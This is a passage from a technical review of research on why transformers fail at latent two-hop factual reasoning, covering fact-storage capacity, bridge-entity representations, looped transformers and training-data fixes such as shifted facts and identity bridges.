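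The study concludes that a model can combine facts about a person only if that person appeared in two-hop contexts during training. This is probably too broad, because Llama 3 8B answered some questions about people who, like Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, never appeared in such a context. The friends of people in the biography-only group had no two-hop sentences either, so all of these questions belong in the last row of the table from Zhang and colleagues. If some people in that group had had friends in the other group, the study could have shown whether the restriction applies to the person in the question or only to the friend.

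### Measuring how much a model has to store

If a model needs a second copy of each fact, it should need more storage capacity. Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025) used this in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* to estimate the number of copies without looking inside the network. They relied on an earlier finding that a transformer can store about 2 bits of factual information per parameter.

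Their invented people had 17 relations to other people, such as "boss" and "best friend", and four other properties. Picking one person out of 1,000 takes log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits, so for a dataset of 1,000 people, the relations alone would require:

| What the model stores | Bits | Parameters needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every fact once | 170,000 | 85,000 |
| Every fact twice | 340,000 | 170,000 |
| Every two-hop answer separately | 2.9 million | 1.4 million |

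The last row is so much larger because each person has 17 × 17 = 289 two-hop answers.

Johnston and colleagues trained models with between 250,000 and 15 million parameters on invented facts about up to 250,000 people and measured how well models of each size learned the two-hop answers. The hypothesis that models store two copies of each fact fit the results far better than either alternative. When the models could write a chain of thought, they handled more facts than two copies would leave room for, and came close to the limit for one copy. This is expected, because writing out the bridge entity lets the model look up both facts in the same place.

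The estimate is rough. On single-hop questions, comparable models stored about 1.6 bits per parameter, a fifth less than the assumed 2. That error is still much smaller than the difference between one copy and two. Models with 12 layers gave less consistent results, perhaps because Johnston and colleagues had tuned the training for 4 layers. They acknowledge that they were testing two assumptions at once, the storage limit and the number of copies.

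Johnston and colleagues also withheld various parts of the two-hop questions from training, while still including every fact as a single-hop question. The models could answer new combinations if each fact had already appeared in the same position in another two-hop question, and failed otherwise. Zhang and colleagues found the same for the second hop, but their model eventually succeeded with first-hop facts it had seen only on their own. The results may differ because Johnston and colleagues deliberately used models barely large enough for the data, which might not have had room to develop a shared representation of each entity.

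Classifiers trained on the hidden states didn't detect the second copy, and they found little evidence of even a first hop. They could identify the bridge entity no better in models that could answer new combinations than in models that had only memorized. The two kinds of model clearly worked differently, so in this case the behavior and the storage measurements revealed more than the hidden states did.

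### Why the right order isn't enough

These studies suggest why a model might store a fact only in layers that run before it identifies the bridge entity. When the model learns a fact about Hay from a sentence that contains the word "Hay", its early layers can store the fact because the name is already available to them. The later layers store a second copy only if training favors it. Back-patching should help in exactly the cases where the later layers lack that copy.

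Balesni and colleagues tested the effect of storage order directly, and their result counts against this explanation. They trained only layers 0 to 12 of Llama 3 8B on the first facts, such as Russ's marriage, and only layers 12 to 24 on the second facts, such as Hay's birthplace. They then trained all the layers on the two-hop examples and repeated the procedure. This should have made the second fact available in later layers than the first, but the model still failed on new two-hop questions, and the probability it gave to the right answers stayed close to chance.

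They also point out that facts scattered at random over the layers would be in the right order half the time. If order were the only obstacle, accuracy should be around 50%, or higher if the model stores some facts more than once.

They suspect that the problem is the form of the bridge entity. Training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches the model to produce "Hay" as an output, while training on "Hay was born in Showing" teaches it to respond to "Hay" as an input. In a two-hop question, the hidden state produced by the first fact must serve as the input for the second, but nothing in training makes the two forms alike. Layers 12 to 24 may hold Hay's birthplace but respond only to the hidden state that the written word "Hay" produces.

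This is compatible with what Zhang and colleagues found. In their model, the upper layers needed both a copy of the fact and training to use the lower layers' representation of the bridge entity. Their retraining provided both at once, so it doesn't show which was harder to get.

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) provides the best evidence so far that the form matters. Shi fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to change one fact, such as a person's citizenship to Japanese, and then asked for the head of state of that person's country. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models answered about 30% of 213 such questions correctly, compared with 51% to 54% of the corresponding questions with the original facts.

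The fine-tuned models could name the new country when asked, but the hidden state for "the country of citizenship of" that person had hardly changed. At layer 24 of Qwen2.5-7B, it was closer to the new country than to the old one in only 38% of the questions, up from 23% before fine-tuning. Shi then replaced this hidden state with the original model's hidden state for "Japan" in the sentence "This is about Japan". Accuracy on a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions rose from 21–28% to 35–55%, depending on the model and how it had learned the fact. When the old country or an unrelated one was inserted instead, accuracy never exceeded 20%.

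The second hop was therefore largely intact, and the models failed because it started from the wrong country. Shi also found that inserting the bridge entity into the original Qwen2.5-7B helped in layers 2 to 10 of 28 but not in late layers, as the "too late" explanation predicts.

The experiment explains why a model often fails to combine a new fact with an old one, but not why Balesni and colleagues saw no success at all with two new facts. The models had already learned a lot about Japan, including its head of state, but they had no established representation of Hay for fine-tuning to target.

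The table from Zhang and colleagues suggests a reason for the difference. Hay's birthplace was never a second hop in training, so questions about Russ belong in the last row, where models always fail. Questions that ask for Scala's creator may belong in the second row, because a model has probably read texts that refer to Scala indirectly and then name its creator.

The 450 two-hop examples about other invented people probably did little to push the models toward a general method, either. By Wang and colleagues' counting method, memorizing these examples means storing 900 single facts and 450 two-hop answers, while combining means storing the same 900 facts and a second copy of 450 birthplaces. Both total 1,350, so combining doesn't reduce the amount to be stored. Balesni and colleagues mention the low ratio of two-hop to single facts as a possible weakness.

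One could test this reading by making the first fact real and the second invented. For example, a researcher might teach a model that Scala's mascot is a heron, then ask for the mascot of the language that Martin Odersky created. The model should do much worse than it did with Nadia Hassan-Virtanen if practice with the second fact is what matters, and about as well if any real fact is enough. Balesni and colleagues tested only cases where the first fact was invented.

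### From small models to large ones

The experiments on small models show that a transformer can learn to state a fact without learning to use it as a second hop. Neither perfect recall nor 2 million training steps changed that. Large language models have the same basic design, so there is no obvious reason why they should be exempt. But these experiments can't show how many facts a large model has learned to use as second hops, because that depends on its training data, and ordinary text is very different from the invented facts used here.

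Most of the invented datasets mention each fact in one or a few fixed forms. A large model's training data mentions Lennon's marriage in thousands of sentences, many of which call him "the singer" or "her husband", so his identity has to be inferred from context. Training on these sentences creates some pressure for later layers to store the fact. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) found that small models could combine facts they had seen only separately if the training data also included a trivial task, repeating the name of each bridge entity. Large models may get this kind of help from ordinary text, which repeats names constantly.

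Learning to combine facts takes a lot of data. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-style models on questions with two to four hops. The models could learn all of them, but the training data they needed grew exponentially with the number of hops, and the number of layers they needed grew linearly. If large models learn in a similar way, they should handle two hops much more often than four, and do best with facts that texts often mention indirectly.

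Recent scores on real facts are consistent with this. Gemini 3 Pro can often name the element whose atomic number equals someone's age at death, although it has probably never seen that combination. The small models can also handle new combinations, as long as the second fact has served as a second hop elsewhere in training, and many texts identify an element by its atomic number without writing that number in digits. This condition might also help explain why the best models did so much better when the bridge entity was a country than when it was a year. Writers often refer to a country indirectly and then mention its capital or language, but they rarely describe a year as the one in which a celebrity was born and then say who won a prize that year. No one has checked whether a large model's training data has this pattern.

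Fine-tuning is an even less certain guide. In the experiment with two invented facts, the open models went through the data only once, and each invented person appeared in very few facts. Balesni and colleagues defend the method by noting that the reversal curse occurs whether models learn facts in fine-tuning or in their original training. That makes it reasonable to expect some similarity here, but their own results differ greatly depending on whether the second fact is real or invented. The failure with Russ and Hay is therefore poor evidence about Lennon and Ono. The success with Scala is better evidence about large models, because Llama 3 8B had to find Odersky through a fact it had learned under these unfavorable conditions.

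## Closing the gap with reused layers or added training data

If a model fails because it stores the second fact only in layers that have already run, running those layers again should help. Back-patching does this once, at a single position, in a trained model. A looped transformer sends all its hidden states through the same layers two or more times, during both training and inference.

In the earlier example, only layer 10 stores whom John Lennon married, but "Lennon" first forms at layer 20. A looped model can recover from this. After the first pass, the hidden states contain Lennon but not Yoko Ono. The model then feeds these hidden states, not the original words, back into layer 1. When layer 10 runs for the second time, Lennon is already there, so the layer can add Yoko Ono. If f is the whole stack of layers and h⁽ʳ⁾ the hidden states after r passes,

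$$h^{(r+1)} = f\big(h^{(r)}\big)$$

The model needs only one copy of the marriage fact, because the same weights serve both hops.

### More passes, longer chains

In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) trained small looped transformers on the same kind of invented facts as Wang and colleagues. In this data, 5% of the facts never appear in a two-hop training question. A four-layer model learned to combine two of these set-aside facts when it ran its layers twice, but not when it ran them once. With four passes, it learned this in about 2,000 epochs (rounds through the training data) instead of 7,000. An ordinary eight-layer model, which does as much computation as four layers run twice, never learned to combine them, however long it trained.

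The looped models learned in three stages. They first memorized the training data, then learned to answer new questions about facts they had practiced combining. They began to combine facts set aside from that practice only when they were almost perfect at the second stage. In the first stage, the bridge entity was not reliably readable with the logit lens, even though the models gave answers. In the second stage, it became readable before the answer did.

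The ordinary eight-layer model stopped at the second stage. For set-aside facts, its bridge entity became readable only from about layer 7, compared with layer 5 for practiced ones. This delay is clearer than most found in large language models. But nothing in training pushed this model to store set-aside facts in its upper layers, either. Looping removes both problems at once, so looping's success doesn't show which mattered more.

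Kohli and colleagues also tested longer chains, adding one hop to the training questions each time a model reached 95% accuracy. A model with six passes learned chains of up to 13 hops, and one with eight passes learned up to 16. Eight passes through four layers amount to 32 layers, or about two per hop. With more passes than in training, the two models could answer questions with up to 17 and 24 hops, respectively. Ordinary models with 8, 16 or 24 layers did not learn to answer questions with more hops than those they had trained on.

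In an earlier version of this experiment, models trained on up to 40 hops did well on 80, but patching showed that their answers depended mainly on the last few relations. If many people share a boss, a long chain of relations can lead from almost anyone to the same person, so the model can ignore where the chain starts. The researchers rebuilt the data so that no relation led from two entities to the same one. The 24-hop result comes from the rebuilt data.

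Extra passes eventually do harm, an effect called overthinking. The correct answer's lead over its closest competitor grew with each pass up to a peak and then shrank. It shrank more slowly in models trained with a varying number of passes, probably because training had taught them to keep an answer they had already computed.

### A readable bridge entity in the wrong form

Looping worked much less well in a harder test by Fu, Guo and colleagues (*DiscoLoop*, 2026). They invented two separate groups of 500 entities, with 5,000 facts each. The models learned all the facts but saw two-hop questions only about the first group.

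| Model | New questions about the first group | Questions about the second group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | under 20% | about 0% |
| Looped transformer | 71.1% | 8.3% |
| DiscoLoop | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

The looped model probably scored low in large part because no entity in the second group was ever a bridge in training. In the data of Kohli and colleagues, by contrast, each entity was the bridge in about 137 training questions on average, even if some facts about it were set aside.

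Yet the looped model completed the first hop correctly. After one pass, the logit lens gave the correct bridge entity a probability of almost 1 in both groups. The model could also recall each individual fact in one pass. The problem was the form of the hidden state. Its cosine similarity to the bridge entity's input embedding was 0.33 in the first group and 0.27 in the second, on a scale where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are unrelated.

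A bridge entity can be perfectly readable and still poorly aligned because the logit lens only compares candidates. Each token's score is the cosine multiplied by the lengths of the two vectors. Suppose that the lengths multiply to 50, that the bridge entity's cosine is 0.3, and that the cosines of the other 1,049 tokens are 0. The bridge entity then scores 15 and the others 0, so its probability is

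$$\frac{e^{15}}{e^{15} + 1049} \approx 99.97\%$$

even though most of the hidden state has nothing to do with it. The second pass receives this mixture where it would normally receive a clean embedding.

To test whether this caused the failures, Fu and colleagues moved the hidden state h towards the embedding w of its own most probable token between the two passes:

$$h \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,h + \alpha\,\mathrm{norm}(w)$$

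They did this at one position and did not retrain the model. With α = 0.1, accuracy on the second group rose from 8.3% to 25.9%, and with α around 0.5 it came close to 100%, so the second hop worked once it started from a vector that the layers could use. The gain can't be due to luck, since the same edit worked for nearly every question and they did not search for the best pair of layers. The edit used the model's own guess, so the researchers did not have to supply the bridge entity.

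DiscoLoop makes this correction part of the architecture. Between passes, it adds to each hidden state an average of all token embeddings, weighted by the probability p that the model currently gives each token v:

$$\tilde h = h + \alpha\,\mathrm{norm}\Big(\sum_v p_v\, w_v\Big)$$

This is like writing "John Lennon" and reading it back, except that the name never appears in the output and the average can include several candidates. On three-hop questions about the second group, DiscoLoop scored roughly 65%, while the plain looped model scored almost zero. When the facts were written as English sentences, DiscoLoop still reached about 95% on two-hop questions about the second group.

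The repair may not work when the task is worded differently. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, rewrote the task as short sentences, and neither a plain looped model nor DiscoLoop answered more than 1.2% of the questions about the second group correctly. They think DiscoLoop failed because the position that gives the answer receives its own first-pass answer back as an embedding. On single-fact questions, the second pass can then copy that answer, so training doesn't teach it to look facts up.

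Their own design, Baton, keeps the decoded embeddings in separate slots. Two of its three versions reached at least 98% when the training rewarded only the final answer. But when trained to predict every token, as language models are, the most successful version peaked at 78% on average and then got worse, ending between 14% and 86% depending on the run. The decline came from the second hop, although the model could still recall both facts.

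### Looping in language models

In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained the largest looped models in these studies, Ouro 1.4B and 2.6B, on 7.7 trillion tokens with four passes through the same layers. On most benchmarks, the two models match ordinary models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

But their multi-hop tests used much smaller models. A six-layer transformer needed fewer training examples to learn three-hop questions about invented people when it ran its layers two or four times. On a task that combined many steps of modular arithmetic, a model that ran three layers four times scored 92.2%, compared with 34.8% for a model with twelve separate layers. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter with or without looping, so the advantage seems to come from using stored facts better, not from storing more of them.

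Mu and Wang tested the full-size Ouro models on questions about boxes and colors. Between the first pass and the third, two-hop accuracy rose from 58% to 94% in the smaller model and from 65% to 99.5% in the larger one. Single-hop accuracy was already at least 95% after the first pass, so the later passes helped mainly with combining facts.

These gains can't come from reaching a stored fact a second time, because the prompt contained all the facts. The first pass may have too few layers left after it finds the right box, or later passes may represent the box in a more useful form. So looping can fix two-hop failures that don't depend on where a model stores its knowledge.

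Overthinking also occurs at this scale. A version of Ouro 2.6B trained to write out its reasoning scored 76% on a set of olympiad problems with four passes, but 39% with eight.

### Practicing the second hop

Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, got an ordinary eight-layer transformer to combine set-aside facts by changing only its training data. In their two-hop questions, an entity comes first, then two relations, as in "*Imagine*, performer, spouse". The bridge entity forms at the second position, where "performer" is. They therefore added a second version of every single fact, with a meaningless placeholder in front:

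| Training example | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hop question | *Imagine* | performer | spouse | Yoko Ono |
| Single fact | John Lennon | spouse | | Yoko Ono |
| Shifted single fact | placeholder | John Lennon | spouse | Yoko Ono |

The shifted version puts Lennon and "spouse" where the second hop needs them but doesn't mention *Imagine*. With this version, accuracy on combinations of held-out facts rose from almost zero to 100% on a small dataset of 200 entities. On a dataset of 2,000 entities, accuracy also rose but had not reached 100% when training ended.

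The model failed if only the set-aside facts had shifted versions. It also failed, even on practiced facts, if the training data contained no two-hop questions. A likely explanation is that the model already has a second copy of the practiced facts for use in two-hop questions, and learns to answer their shifted versions from that copy. It then handles the shifted set-aside facts the same way, which puts them where the second hop can use them. Venuto and Venuto suggest a similar link between the two groups of facts, but they did not look inside the network to check.

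### Why repeating a name can help

A model might also need to learn that Lennon as an answer and Lennon as an input are the same person. Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Feature Resemblance*, proved that this requires explicit training examples in a very simple model, which has one attention layer followed by a linear layer. The training data contains three kinds of example:

- "*Imagine*, performer" → John Lennon
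- "John Lennon, spouse" → Yoko Ono
- "John Lennon, same" → John Lennon

The third kind is called an identity bridge. One test question is "*Imagine*, spouse", and the correct answer is Yoko Ono. The trained model gets every such question right with identity bridges, but does no better than chance without them.

The proof follows the vectors that the attention layer produces for "Imagine" and "Lennon". They start out random and nearly perpendicular. Each training example then moves the vector of its entity x in roughly the direction

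$$\Delta(Vx) \propto u_y - \sum_k p_k u_k$$

where V is the attention layer's value matrix, y is the correct answer, u is the vector that the output layer associates with an answer, and p is the probability the model currently gives it. "*Imagine*, performer" and "John Lennon, same" have the same correct answer, so they push the vectors for "Imagine" and "Lennon" in the same direction. These pushes soon outweigh the random starting values, and the two vectors become almost parallel.

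The linear layer then learns to turn Lennon's vector plus "spouse" into Yoko Ono. Because the vector for "Imagine" is now nearly the same as Lennon's, combining it with "spouse" also gives Yoko Ono. Without identity bridges, the examples push "Imagine" towards Lennon and "Lennon" towards Ono, so their vectors stay nearly perpendicular and what the layer learns about Lennon doesn't transfer to "Imagine".

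The second-hop examples still pull the two vectors apart, so the proof assumes that the other two kinds appear κ times as often. If all pushes are equally strong and different answers lie in perpendicular directions, the cosine between the vectors is about

$$\frac{\kappa}{\sqrt{\kappa^2 + 1}}$$

or 0.95 for κ = 3. In experiments with κ = 3, Xu and colleagues measured 0.91. GPT-2 models trained on the same kind of data got 99.7% of the test questions right with identity bridges and none without.

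But the test question leaves out "performer", and the model answers because it treats the song as if it were the singer, which is hardly two-hop reasoning. Biran and colleagues used the same kind of prompt, "The spouse of *Imagine* is", to detect shortcuts.

*Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* also found that the models had learned a direct link from e1 to e3. Their accuracy was nearly perfect when each entity had one first-hop relation, but fell steadily as the number rose to nine. This drop is expected from a direct link, because if *Imagine* has a performer, a producer and a director, each with a spouse, a link from the song to "spouse" doesn't specify whose spouse is meant. Stronger regularization, which penalizes complicated solutions, restored much of the accuracy and brought the hidden state for "performer of *Imagine*" closer to the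 one for "Lennon".

Venuto and Venuto tried identity bridges on their own data, with 20 relations and no two-hop questions, and accuracy stayed at zero. Their shifted facts worked without identity bridges, so the proof that identity bridges are necessary does not extend to models that also train on two-hop questions.

### From a repair to a cause

The small models had learned both facts and could combine them after a repair that supplied no two-hop answers about those facts, which rules out the most pessimistic explanation of their failures. Venuto and Venuto's result shows that an ordinary transformer can do this in a single pass, so looping is not necessary. Zhang and colleagues got better results on held-out facts with a looped model, which fits the view that models often cannot access the second fact.

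The editing experiment by Fu and colleagues goes further, because changing one thing in a trained model removed nearly every failure. The cause in that model was the form in which it represented the bridge entity. But the model was looped, so it could still look up the second fact after identifying the bridge entity. An ordinary model may both represent the bridge entity in the wrong form and identify it too late to look up the second fact, in which case fixing only one problem could achieve little. This might be why back-patching leaves many failures unrepaired, since it sends "Lennon" back to the right layers in a form they may not be able to use.

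Results from looped models trained from scratch are weaker evidence about what causes the gap. Looping simultaneously makes every fact available again, adds computation, and makes the model less likely to memorize two-hop answers during training. GPT-6 Astra's long chains are similarly hard to interpret because, even if the model is looped, as reported, it also differs from its predecessors in size and training.

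A better comparison would train a looped and a non-looped language model on the same text and test both on two-hop questions for which they know both facts. Fu and colleagues trained three looped 440-million-parameter models on 20 billion tokens of ordinary text, but no non-looped model. They reported results only on general benchmarks, where DiscoLoop averaged 50.5 and the plain looped model 49.3. If missing copies of facts are the main problem, a looped model's advantage should be largest for facts that rarely appear as a second hop in the training text, and small for facts that often do.
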